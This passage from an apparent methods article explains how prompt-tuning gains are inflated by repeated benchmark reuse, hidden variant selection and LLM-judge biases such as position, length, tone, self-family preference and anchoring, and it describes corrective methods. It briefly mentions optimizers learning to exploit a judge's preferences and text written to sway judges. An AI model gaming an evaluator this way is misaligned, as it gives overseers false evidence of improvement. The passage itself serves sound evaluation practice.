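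*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies this idea to agents that keep changing themselves and testing each change on the same benchmark. With its method, REUSE, the agent learns only whether it may keep a change. REUSE then divides the permitted error rate among all possible sequences of decisions.

The correction needed depends on what feedback the developer can act on. If a developer plans at most three tests, learns only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass, the third test can only follow two fails. The developer therefore can't use the feedback to find a lucky prompt, and dividing a 5% error rate by three is enough. If the developer also continues after passes, there are 1,023 possible histories that can precede a test in a series of ten. Dividing the 5% equally among these histories means that each gain must exceed 3.9 standard errors, instead of 1.6 for a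 single test. With exact scores as feedback, the number of histories is far larger.

Benchmarks that report several scores per submission are even harder to reuse. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that when users can weight many criteria as they like, the number of items needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions require about ten times as many items. In simulated attacks on four collections of language model tests, some attackers ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out items. The paper does not establish how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

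Ordinary development has caused less overfitting than the theory allows, as *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found for the Kaggle competitions. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) offers an explanation. In its experiments, one agent searches for a good training strategy using a validation set, and another must reproduce the result from only a short description and the training data. A strategy that fits into a few words can't contain much information about particular test items. The researchers could still make the agents overfit by giving them access to the validation data.

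By that reasoning, a one-sentence prompt edit is less likely to be tailored to the test than a long prompt with dozens of special cases. An accidental second look is therefore less worrying with a short edit, but this doesn't justify planning one.

### Disclosing the number of tries

Readers who see only the winner's score can't correct for the other configurations the developer tried. A simple method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of configurations tried. With the repaired grader, the running example had 16 fixes and 6 breaks. A useless prompt would do at least that well about 2.6% of the time, so the result is significant at the 5% level for one try but not for two, let alone 40.

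Bonferroni's correction is valid however alike the configurations are, but it is too strict when they are very similar. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could survive, given how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. If all $k$ variants are only as good as the competitor, the chance that the best of them leads by more than $m$ is

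$$P(M > m) = E_G\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{m-G}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)^k\right]$$

Here $M$ is the best variant's lead, with every score in units of its own standard error. $G$ is the part of the chance error that all the variants' leads share, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two variants' scores. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$. Once $G$ is fixed, the remaining errors are independent, so the probability that all $k$ leads stay below $m$ is the probability for one lead raised to the $k$th power. The formula averages this over $G$.

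Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions at Meta. Depending on the correlation between them, 27 versions need the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, roughly 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for a single try and 2.9 under Bonferroni's correction.

Most leads between neighbouring models on a leaderboard are not statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of variants tried. Yang and Chen found this for 391 of the 394 such leads they examined on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Of the other three, the third-placed model's lead is no longer significant if its developer tried three or more variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant after every adjustment they show.

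The correlation is hard to guess. For five fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model, it was 0.90 across all items but only about 0.46 between overall scores, which averaged two tests with equal weight. Because the smaller test had 1,319 items to the other's 14,042, it contributed about 91% of the noise in the average, and the versions agreed less on that test. When Yang and Chen accounted for the grouping of the larger test's questions into subjects, the correlation between overall scores rose to 0.92.

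The count is therefore more useful when reported with each losing configuration's result on every item. A developer should disclose whether earlier scores guided later attempts, because Yang and Chen's guarantee covers only a fixed list of candidates. Passing their test shows only that at least one variant, not necessarily the published one, beats the competitor.

Correcting for the number of tries doesn't correct for a fault in the test. Before the grader was repaired, the example had 36 fixes and 6 breaks. That result would stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for about 35,000 tries, even though the faulty grader had produced two-thirds of the gain.

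### The winner or the whole procedure

A developer who uses an automatic optimizer can report either the future performance of the prompt it returned or the performance to expect from running the optimizer again on new development items and deploying whatever it returns. A company that ships one prompt needs the first figure, while a company that runs the optimizer separately for each customer needs the second.

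In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu and colleagues define the procedure's performance as

$$\theta(B) = E\left[\mu\left(W, \hat{a}(B; D)\right)\right]$$

where $D$ is a sample of development items, $B$ is the budget for the search, $\hat{a}(B; D)$ is the prompt that the optimizer returns, and $\mu$ is that prompt's expected score on a fresh item $W$. The average runs over possible development samples, the optimizer's own randomness and fresh items. A winner's score on the items that chose it leaves all of this out.

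Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has ended and needs items that the optimizer never used. The evaluator freezes a shortlist of candidates and randomly divides the new items into two halves. Scores on one half set a weight for each candidate, and scores on the other half, averaged with those weights, give the estimate. A candidate with score $s_k$ gets the weight

$$q_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{s_l/\tau}}$$

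where a small $\tau$ puts nearly all the weight on the best candidate and a large $\tau$ spreads it out. The evaluator repeats this with ten random splits and averages the results. Within each split, no item both sets the weights and supplies the score.

The ten splits reuse the same items, so they aren't ten independent tests. To get a confidence interval, the evaluator calculates how much each item contributed to the estimate, both through its score and through its effect on the weights. The evaluator then randomly reweights the items 2,000 times and records how much the estimate changes. This bootstrap doesn't require rerunning the optimizer.

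Weighting the candidates gives more accurate confidence intervals than picking the best one in each split. When two candidates are nearly tied, a few items can change which one wins, and the usual formula misses that source of variation. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time with a single winner, and at least 93.7% of the time with weights.

In other simulations, every candidate had the same true score of about 60%, and each test had 500 items. The raw score of the best of three candidates was 1.5 points too high on average, and that of the best of 50 was 4.0 points too high, while SIREN's average error stayed within 0.3 points. A system with 50 candidates beat an equally good system with three candidates in 94% of the runs. In a similar simulation with 50 candidates, a standard 95% confidence interval around the winner's score contained the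 true value only 49% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also tried SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, with eleven open-weight models and four search budgets. They searched with both random search and DSPy, a program that optimizes prompts. For each combination, they recorded whether a method correctly showed if tuning had improved on the default prompt.

| Questions and search | Excess of winner's score, in points | Right verdicts from winner's score | Right verdicts from SIREN |
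|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

For example, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics with its default prompt. After a DSPy search with a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the winner scored 21.4%, an apparent gain of 1.8 points. SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, which matched the reference value and was slightly below the default prompt's score.

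But the reference values in the table come from SIREN's own weighting rule. In these experiments $\tau$ was 1 and scores ran from 0 to 1, so a candidate that scored ten points higher got only about 10% more weight. If one prompt on a shortlist of ten scores 40% and the others 30%, the weighted score is 31.1%, while the plain average is 31.0%. A developer who deploys the best prompt needs that prompt's own score, which is 40% in this example. Much of the 3.06-point excess may therefore reflect how much better the best prompt really is than the rest of the shortlist.

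Xu and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the two rules. When they compared each method with its own target, the winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and both gave the right verdict in 165 of 176 cases. This comparison probably favors the winner's score, because it treats the saved results as the truth and the winner's score comes from those same results. The simulations are better evidence of how luck affects the scores, because the true score is known. The MMLU-Pro experiments mainly show that a verdict can depend on whether the developer will deploy one prompt or a weighted mixture.

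Nested cross-validation measures the whole procedure more directly. The evaluator divides the items into five parts, runs the entire search on four, and scores the returned prompt on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been set aside once. Xu and colleagues did this on the law questions with one model, Qwen3-8B, using 20 complete searches. The returned prompts scored 32.4% on average. SIREN's estimate for its weighted rule was 32.7%, and that rule scored 32.0% on the items set aside. The three numbers are close, but results from one model on one subject aren't enough to show that the methods are interchangeable.

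### Correcting every place on a leaderboard

Leaderboard maintainers can't rerun each company's search, but they usually have every model's result on every item. RULER, the resampling method from *SOTA or Luck?*, uses those results to estimate how much luck typically contributes to each rank. Its developers, Xu and colleagues, are a different team from SIREN's.

The method draws $m$ tasks at random from the benchmark's $N$ tasks, with replacement, and ranks the models again on that smaller set. It then compares the new winner's score on the resample with the same model's score on the full benchmark. The resampled winner usually did better on the resample, because that is partly why it won. After $R$ repetitions, the adjustment for first place is

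$$\hat{b} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \times \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(\text{winner's score on resample } r - \text{its score on the full benchmark}\right)$$

The square root scales the excess down because scores on a smaller set of tasks are noisier than scores on the full benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and each resample has 268. The resampled winner's excess averages about 1.5 points, which the square root reduces to 1.12. Two models share first place, so each gets the average of the first- and second-place adjustments, 0.90 points. Their score falls from 79.2% to 78.3%.

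The ordinary bootstrap underestimates how much luck inflates the winner's score, and resampling fewer than $N$ tasks reduces this error. The observed gaps between models are partly luck, but full-size resampling carries them over as if they were real, so a lucky leader keeps winning. With fewer tasks, the noise is larger relative to those gaps, and close competitors change places more often. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. After correction, the excess was 0.46 points with full-size resamples and 0.21 with RULER's smaller ones.

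Across the team's 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50. Seven of the 14 adjustments exceeded 1 point. On SWE-bench Verified, the median increase in the top score during 2025 was 0.8 points, slightly less than the estimated inflation. An increase of that size could be real, but the benchmark alone is poor evidence that it is.

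To check the method, the team divided each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. The average error in the leader's score was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. These errors are larger than those on a full benchmark because each half has fewer tasks. The correction worked least well on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, where it was most needed, reducing the error only from 7.83 points to 3.22.

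The resamples also show how uncertain the order is. A model's rank interval is the range of places in which it finished in at least 80% of the resamples. On SWE-bench Verified, this interval runs from first to sixth for both leaders. RULER puts neighbouring models in the same tier if all their intervals share at least one rank, so the top tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 models, or 29 with 99% intervals.

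RULER assumes that tasks are independent draws from a wider population, but SWE-bench Verified takes all 500 of its tasks from 12 software projects. When the team let tasks from the same project vary together, the adjustment for first place hardly changed, at 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 models to four. RULER can also subtract too much when one model is clearly ahead. In a test with two models whose true scores were 50% and 60%, the winner's score was less than 0.01 points too high on average, but RULER subtracted 0.18 points.

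A developer who still has the results of the 39 losing prompts can apply the same calculation to all 40. The adjustment applies only to the winner's score, not the baseline's. The calculation doesn't account for variation between repeated runs of the models or the judge. It also can't detect contamination or correct for a search in which earlier scores guided later prompts.

### Sets of possible winners

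Sometimes the choice of configuration matters more than the exact score. *The Leaderboard Lottery* recommends replacing the single winner with a confidence set, a list that contains the truly best model with 95% probability. The method resamples the test questions many times, keeping all the models' results on each question together, to estimate how large a lead chance can produce. It drops a model only if some rival leads it by more than that. On six leaderboard tasks, the 95% sets contained 8 to 35 models. RULER's tiers don't carry the 95% guarantee because they only summarize how ranks vary between resamples.

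A long list of prompts that could be the best can still be useful. If 12 of the 40 are on it, the developer may as well choose the cheapest or shortest of them and shouldn't announce the top scorer as a discovery. The baseline should be among the candidates, because even the best prompt may not improve on it. If the baseline ends up on the list, the results don't show that any prompt beats it.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) provides a confidence set of models and an interval for the winner's true score, using the same data that chose the winner. On Chatbot Arena ratings, the set contained just one model. For leaderboards that keep growing, *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops sets of possible ranks that stay valid however often someone looks at them.

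### When no untouched items remain

A developer may discover the problem only after using every item in the search. Not all of the remedies still work at that point.

| Remedy | What it estimates | What it needs | Works on items already used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final test | The frozen winner's gain | New items and one run of each configuration | No |
| SIREN | The score of a weighted shortlist | New items and a frozen shortlist | No |
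| Nested cross-validation | The whole procedure's performance | Many complete searches | Yes, if the search can start afresh |
| RULER | The luck in the winner's score | Every candidate's result on every item | Yes, for a fixed list |
| Confidence set | Which candidates could be best | Every candidate's result on every item | Yes, for a fixed list |
| Bonferroni's correction | Whether any candidate beats the baseline | The number of tries | Yes, for a fixed list |

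Writing or collecting new items is still the best option, and detecting a large gain takes few of them. If the true gain is 15 points and the configurations disagree on 21% of items, as they did before the grader was repaired, about 75 new items give an 80% chance of detecting it. Questions that users send in after the developer has frozen the prompt are a natural source. The new items should be of the same kind as the old ones. Otherwise, a smaller gain may mean only that the prompt helps less on a different kind of question.

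If the developer can't get new items but wrote all the prompts before seeing any scores, they can use the saved results instead. They can choose the best prompt on a random half of the items, score it on the other half, and average over many such splits. In RULER's simulation, a correction built this way reduced the excess from 1.41 points to 0.06, though it varied more across simulated benchmarks than RULER's own correction did.

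If earlier scores shaped later prompts, splitting the saved results doesn't work, because both halves have already influenced the prompts and neither is a fair test. An optimizer can start from scratch on part of the items, as in nested cross-validation, but a person who spent two weeks reading failures can't forget them. In that case, the developer can report the gain as a result on the development items, state how many prompts came before the winner, and make no claim about other items until new ones are available.

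## The view that the judge produced the gain

A gain that also appears on untouched items can still come from the judge. If a judge scores short answers higher regardless of quality, a prompt edit that shortens the answers will raise the score on both old and new items.

Like any other fault in the measurement, a judge's bias creates a gain only if it affects the two configurations differently. If $b_{\text{new}}$ and $b_{\text{old}}$ are the average amounts by which the judge overscores each configuration's answers, then

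$$\text{judged gain} = \text{real gain} + (b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}})$$

The judge's bias can affect the gain only if the answers from the two runs differ in something the judge reacts to, or if the judging differs between the runs.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described the three best-known biases of LLM judges. Judges could prefer an answer because of its position, because it was long, or because they had written it. The paper tested models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer judges behave differently in several ways.

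### Length and style

In one of the 2023 tests, the researchers had GPT-4 rephrase a list from an answer without adding information, then inserted the new list above the original. Judges that correctly called two identical answers a tie could still prefer the padded version.

Judges from 2026 tend to do the opposite. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran the same tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They took pairs of answers in which one was better, made a change to one answer that shouldn't affect the verdict, and counted how often the verdict changed. When they padded the better answer, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 85%. When they rewrote it in an emotional tone, accuracy fell to 30%.

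An effect of that size could produce almost any gain. On those pairs, the better answer wins 97% of the time in a neutral tone and 30% in an emotional one, so an edit that only removed the emotion could raise the win rate by 67 points. Few real edits change the tone that much. An older model wrote the rewrites and may also have made the answers less clear, in which case part of the drop reflects a real loss of quality.

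Invented citations had a similar effect. Adding one to the better answer cut median accuracy from 67% to 31%, while adding one to the worse answer raised it to 89%. An edit that stops a model from citing sources might therefore look like an improvement, though the test doesn't show whether judges would react the same way to real citations.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict across 21 judges (at most about 0.01). Judges could still react to padding, because opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was a cut-off version of the other, and all five usually chose the complete one. Most of them also preferred longer answers in general, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones.

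A developer should therefore start by comparing the average length of the old and new answers. If it has barely changed, length is an unlikely explanation. If it has changed, the developer can look only at items where the two answers are about equally long, or fit a model that predicts the verdict from the difference in length and use its prediction for a difference of zero. A gain that stays about the same size has passed the check. One that disappears may have come from length, but it may still be real, because adding a missing step improves an answer and also makes it longer.

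Rewriting the baseline's answers separates style from content more directly. A model puts the old answers into the new format and tone without changing what they say, someone checks a sample, and the judge scores them again. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates similar tests by reformatting answers, paraphrasing them and changing their length. If the rewritten baseline scores as well as the new configuration, the gain comes from style. The developer should then drop any claim that the answers became more accurate. A claim that they became easier to read may still be right, but it needs evidence from readers.

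An optimizer that keeps whatever scores highest can learn to exploit a judge's preferences without anyone intending it. People can also write text to sway a judge. Reading the winning answers helps catch both.

### The order of the answers

When a judge compares two answers, one of them has to come first. If the harness always puts the baseline first and the new answer second, a judge's bias toward the second position will look like a gain.

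Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. With Qwen 3 8B as the judge, two equally good configurations shown in a fixed order would split the wins about 69 to 31. It also gave nearly the same verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, so a rerun would have reproduced the false gain.

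Answer order affects many newer judges much less. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the answers changed 37 of 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, beyond those that changed when the same prompt was sent twice. For the 2026 judges, it changed at most 6. But a good result on one dataset doesn't rule out position bias on another. Norman and colleagues measured a gap of only 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on news summaries and found 908 pairs on which its preference depended on the order. In 794 of them, it chose whichever summary came second.

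The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and count a split verdict as a tie. Suppose the new prompt's answer always comes second and wins 130 of 200 comparisons, or 65%. When the judge sees both orders, the new prompt wins both times on 70 items, loses both times on 60 and splits the other 70. Counting each tie as half a win gives 52.5%, so most of the apparent lead came from position. If the new prompt still won about 65% with both orders counted, position would be ruled out as the cause.

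The share of split verdicts is itself a useful warning. If a judge picks the new answer with probability $q$ regardless of its position, and the two verdicts are independent, they disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55.4% of pairs split in a panel of older open-weight judges, which random noise of this kind can't explain. Counting the splits as ties removed the position effect, but it also discarded any real preference the judges had on those pairs.

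Tests of judges can have the same fault. In an early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for judges, the correct answer always came first, and most judges got a meaningless perfect score for consistency. The current version shows every pair in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50%.

### The judge's own model family

Judges sometimes give higher scores to answers from models of their own family, such as a Qwen judge scoring a Qwen model. This bias is hard to measure because the family's answers may really be better. To isolate it, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families wrote the answers, and each family judged answers from all four.

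The Qwen judges gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available credit, and the other three families' judges gave the same answers 54.4% on average. The difference, 7.6 points, is the family preference. Comparing the Qwen judges' credit for Qwen with their credit for other families would have inflated the figure to 16 points, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel. The Yi judges also had a preference of 7.6 points, but that method showed none because Yi's answers were weaker. Across the four families, the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

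Familiarity may explain part of a judge's preference for text from its own model family. Such text was about twice as predictable to the judge, per token, as other text. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the measured preference shrank by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference.

Those were older models, but *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were each somewhat less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own model family. However, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that some older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and that Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality deserved.

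Family preference can't easily explain a gain from a prompt edit, because the same model wrote both sets of answers and the preference mostly cancels out. It matters when a developer replaces one company's model with another's and the judge belongs to the new model's family. If a 15-point gain falls to 8 under judges from two unrelated families, family preference probably caused some of the original gain. If the gain stays near 15, family preference contributed little or nothing.

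### Labels and earlier scores

Anything in the judge's prompt besides the question and the answer can affect the score. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one answer as new, from 2025, and the other as old, from 1950, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points and a Gemini model's by 16. On creative writing, it moved them by 16 and 4 points. Model names have little effect on newer judges. When Lukassen and colleagues put a famous current model's name on the worse answer and an old model's name on the better one, at most 6 of 100 verdicts changed beyond chance. They didn't test labels such as "baseline" and "improved", which a developer might easily leave in the prompt.

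Labels can also state a decision. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, studied systems that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. They asked judges to rate how well justified each decision was, from 0 to 10. When they reversed the decision but kept the evidence the same, the score moved by more than 2 points in 53% to 99% of pairs. Some movement is appropriate because a good judge should score a wrong decision lower, but the judges often failed to score correct decisions above incorrect ones and sometimes scored them lower. The same models did much better when they saw no decision and decided for themselves whether the entries matched. That is a different task, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of the label alone.

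The August 2026 study by Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how seeing an earlier score affects a judge. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Sometimes the judge saw only the task, the text and the criteria. At other times it also saw that the text was a revision, the attempt number, and an earlier score that the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. The texts were the same in both cases, so the scores should have been the same too.

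Over 185,271 valid evaluations, the average score fell for all eight judge models when this information was present, by between 0.009 and 0.706 points. The drop was statistically clear for seven of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell the most, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. The many evaluations make the averages precise for these texts, but there were only 20 texts, and none of the judges was released in 2026. The study also can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number.

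Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the extra information didn't help in the one scoring task where the researchers tried it with that model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop from 0.43 points to 0.63. The instruction to ignore the information did help in a separate task where GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into categories after seeing a wrong label.

These results matter most for refinement loops, in which a system revises an answer until a judge passes it. If the judge sees that the previous draft scored 2.5, it may score a much better draft too low. The loop then rejects good work and runs more rounds than it needs. Comparing a first draft scored without any history to a final draft scored with it would understate the loop's benefit.

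The same effect can create a gain if a team includes a history only when scoring the baseline. Suppose a team scored its old system inside such a loop but scores the new system's answers without a history. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and texts like those in the study, the new system's pass rate would be about 14 points higher even if the answers were identical. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only low earlier scores, so their results don't show whether a high earlier score would raise the next one.

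To check whether labels affected the judge's scores, the developer removes names, dates, earlier scores and attempt numbers, replaces configuration names with random codes, and has the judge score every answer in a fresh call. If the gain disappears, it came from the labels, but if it stays the same, something else caused it.

### A judge that changed between the runs

A developer who scored the baseline in March and the new version in June may have used two different judges. Providers sometimes put a new model behind an old name, and teams edit their judge prompts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared rankings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and found that about 5 of 45 pairs changed order. Judge versions can also differ in severity, which raises or lowers every score from one of the runs.

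Small changes to the judge's prompt can alter many scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score the same answers from 1 to 5 under different prompts. Listing the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed about 24% of the scores on one dataset. Adding a reference answer marked as a 5 changed about 46%. These figures count changes in both directions, so the average score may have moved much less.

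The broadest evidence on judge design comes from *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026), which tested ten reasoning models on two tasks. In the first, judges rated how positive or toxic more than 500 sentences were, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of human readers. They varied the model, the prompt's level of detail and the rating scale, then converted every rating to a 1-to-7 scale.

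Changing only the rating scale moved a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points, or about 15% of the range. Most of this came from toxicity ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, possibly because judges read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. With that scale excluded, the choice of scale moved toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points on average.

In the second task, judges saw 600 difficult questions with a model's answer and the correct answer, and decided whether the model was right. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% and changed little with the design, but the kind of mistake did change. Vaugrante and Hagendorff use "leniency" in an unusual sense, to mean the share of a judge's errors that are wrong answers marked as correct. This share fell by 28.9 percentage points, from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the most detailed one. Switching models changed it by up to 56.1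 points.

These numbers sound alarming but have a small effect on the pass rate. If a judge makes errors on a share $e$ of items, and a share $L$ of those errors are wrong answers marked as correct, then

$$\text{measured pass rate} - \text{true pass rate} = eL - e(1-L) = e(2L-1)$$

The average error rate was 3.5%. At that rate, the short prompt overstates the pass rate by 2.2 points and the detailed one by 0.2, so switching from the detailed prompt to the short one would create a gain of about 2 points. Even a 56.1-point change in leniency would create a gain of about 4 points. On tasks like this one, where the judge is given the correct answer, a change of judge is a poor explanation for a 15-point jump.

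Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that judges are broadly trustworthy in aggregate. On the rating task, a judge's average differed from the human average by only 0.11 points across all designs. But the accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, because for 553 of the 600 questions, the verdict counted as right was the one most judges gave. Judges also disagreed much more on hard cases. On the 47 most ambiguous questions, two judges that differed only in the model gave different verdicts 36.5% of the time. A benchmark consisting mostly of such cases would be far more sensitive to a change of judge.

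Developers can easily detect a change of judge if they saved the old answers. They mix the old and new answers together and score them all again with the same judge version, prompt, scale and settings. If the baseline averaged 3.6 in March and the new version averaged 4.1 in June, the gain was 0.5 points. If the March answers now get 4.0, the change of judge produced 0.4 of those points. If they get 3.6 again, a changed judge isn't the cause. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cites an earlier audit that kept the items fixed, varied the judge, and found that upgraded judges were not interchangeable with the ones they replaced.

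Teams that evaluate often can detect the problem earlier by having the judge repeatedly score a small set of fixed answers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, partway through and at the end. Because the essays were identical each time, a shift in their scores beyond ordinary variation would have suggested a change in the judge. In practice, the check caught a judge that failed on all 12 because its provider had restricted access.

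### The question the judge answers

When a judge scores accuracy, clarity and tone in one call, one score may affect the others. Psychologists call this the halo effect in human raters, who tend to give someone who makes a good impression better marks for everything. If a prompt edit improves only the tone and the judge's accuracy score rises too, the developer may report a gain in accuracy that didn't happen.

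*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has its language-model judges score one criterion per call in its main runs. The check is to have the judge score accuracy alone, in a separate call, for both configurations. If the accuracy gain disappears, a halo effect probably produced it.

Separate questions don't remove every bias. Lukassen and colleagues also tested judges that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Replacing one overall question with six narrower ones barely changed their average bias, and all eight of these judges still reacted strongly to an emotional tone.

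The wording of the question put to a judge can matter more than the number of questions. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing and is ineligible both because its assets are too high and because it owns a suitable home. A model's explanation mentions only the assets. That reason is correct, but a family that acts on it will be turned down again. Judges asked whether the reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation of this kind. A strong judge asked whether acting on the explanation would work could tell the useful ones from the rest. A developer who claims that a new prompt gives better advice should therefore check that the gain holds when the judge is asked whether acting on the advice would work.

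### Answers with a known score

Control answers are answers whose correct score is known in advance, such as a blank, the same vague paragraph for every item, or a good answer to a different question. A judge that gives a blank answer a 3 out of 5 isn't measuring quality, at least at the low end.

*HandsOnAid* (2026), an evaluation of a first-aid assistant, mixed 45 controls with the real answers, including reference answers, clear-sounding but useless ones, and six with a deliberately dangerous instruction. Four judges from different developers scored all 45 in the correct range and caught every dangerous instruction. On the real answers, pairs of judges gave the same score only 53% to 64% of the time, and were within one point of each other 92% to 98% of the time. Controls like these show that a judge can tell very good answers from very bad ones, but not that it can detect a gain of a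 quarter of a point.

A judge can pass one control and fail another. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B correctly called a tie in all 40 comparisons of identical written answers but named a winner in all 40 comparisons of two empty answers. If one configuration sometimes returns nothing, a developer needs to know how the judge handles empty answers.

Shuffling the answers can help test whether the judge produced the gain. For each configuration, the developer pairs every question with an answer that configuration wrote for a different question. Neither set answers the questions, so neither should win. If the judge prefers the new configuration's shuffled answers in 60% of pairs, it is reacting to something other than whether they answer the question, most likely style. A result near 50% is reassuring but does not rule out a style preference, because a judge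 that gives every irrelevant answer the lowest score may still favor one style among relevant answers.

### A judge from another developer

A second judge from a different developer guards against a judge's preference for its own model family and the oddities of a single model. The second judge has to be good at the task. Otherwise, a smaller gain may only mean that it can't recognize better answers. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify objectively correct answers.

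If the gain is about the same under both judges, preferences unique to the first judge probably didn't cause it. But judges from different developers often share preferences. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, when an emotional tone changed one 2026 judge's verdict on a prompt, it also changed another's 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the one judge's verdict stayed the same. Two judges may therefore agree because the tone influenced both.

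If the gain shrinks sharply under the second judge, people should decide which judge is right by reading the pairs on which the judges disagree, and some on which they agree, without knowing which configuration produced each answer. The gain stands if the readers also prefer the new answers, and is in serious doubt if they show no preference. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained readers gave the same verdict on only 266 of 400 pairs, so a developer who wants 60 agreed verdicts should have both readers judge about 90 pairs.

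## Whether a judge should explain its scores

Developers often prompt a judge to give reasons as well as a score. When the scores show a surprisingly large gain, reading those reasons is one of the quickest checks a developer can make, though researchers disagree about how much this helps. Writing reasons can make a judge's verdicts more consistent, but the reasons can leave out what affected the score, and sometimes the explanation itself creates a gain.

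### Reasons before or after the score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. If a judge writes its reasons first, they shape the score that follows. Reasons written after the score can only justify it.

*LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) is an early demonstration. It used 25 sets of four to six machine-written dialogues, each with faults such as repetition or contradiction. Judges rated each set ten times per prompt, from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The table shows the average scores for three of the judges under one style of prompt.

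| Judge | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

The June version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 3.26 when it wrote the score before its reasons and 5.34 when it wrote the reasons first. Higher scores mean more severe problems, so its judgments were harsher when the reasons came first. The average was 3.13 when it gave only a score, so adding reasons afterward made almost no difference, as one would expect if they come too late to affect the score.

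With the November version, the order of the score and the reasons hardly mattered, but asking for reasons raised the average by 0.95 points even when they came after the score. Reasons given after the score can't have caused this, but the prompt's instruction to point out issues may have made the judge look for more of them. With another style of prompt, which showed a sample output, asking for reasons after the score lowered the same model's average from 8.18 to 7.55. Asking for an explanation changes the judge's prompt, and this can move scores in either direction.

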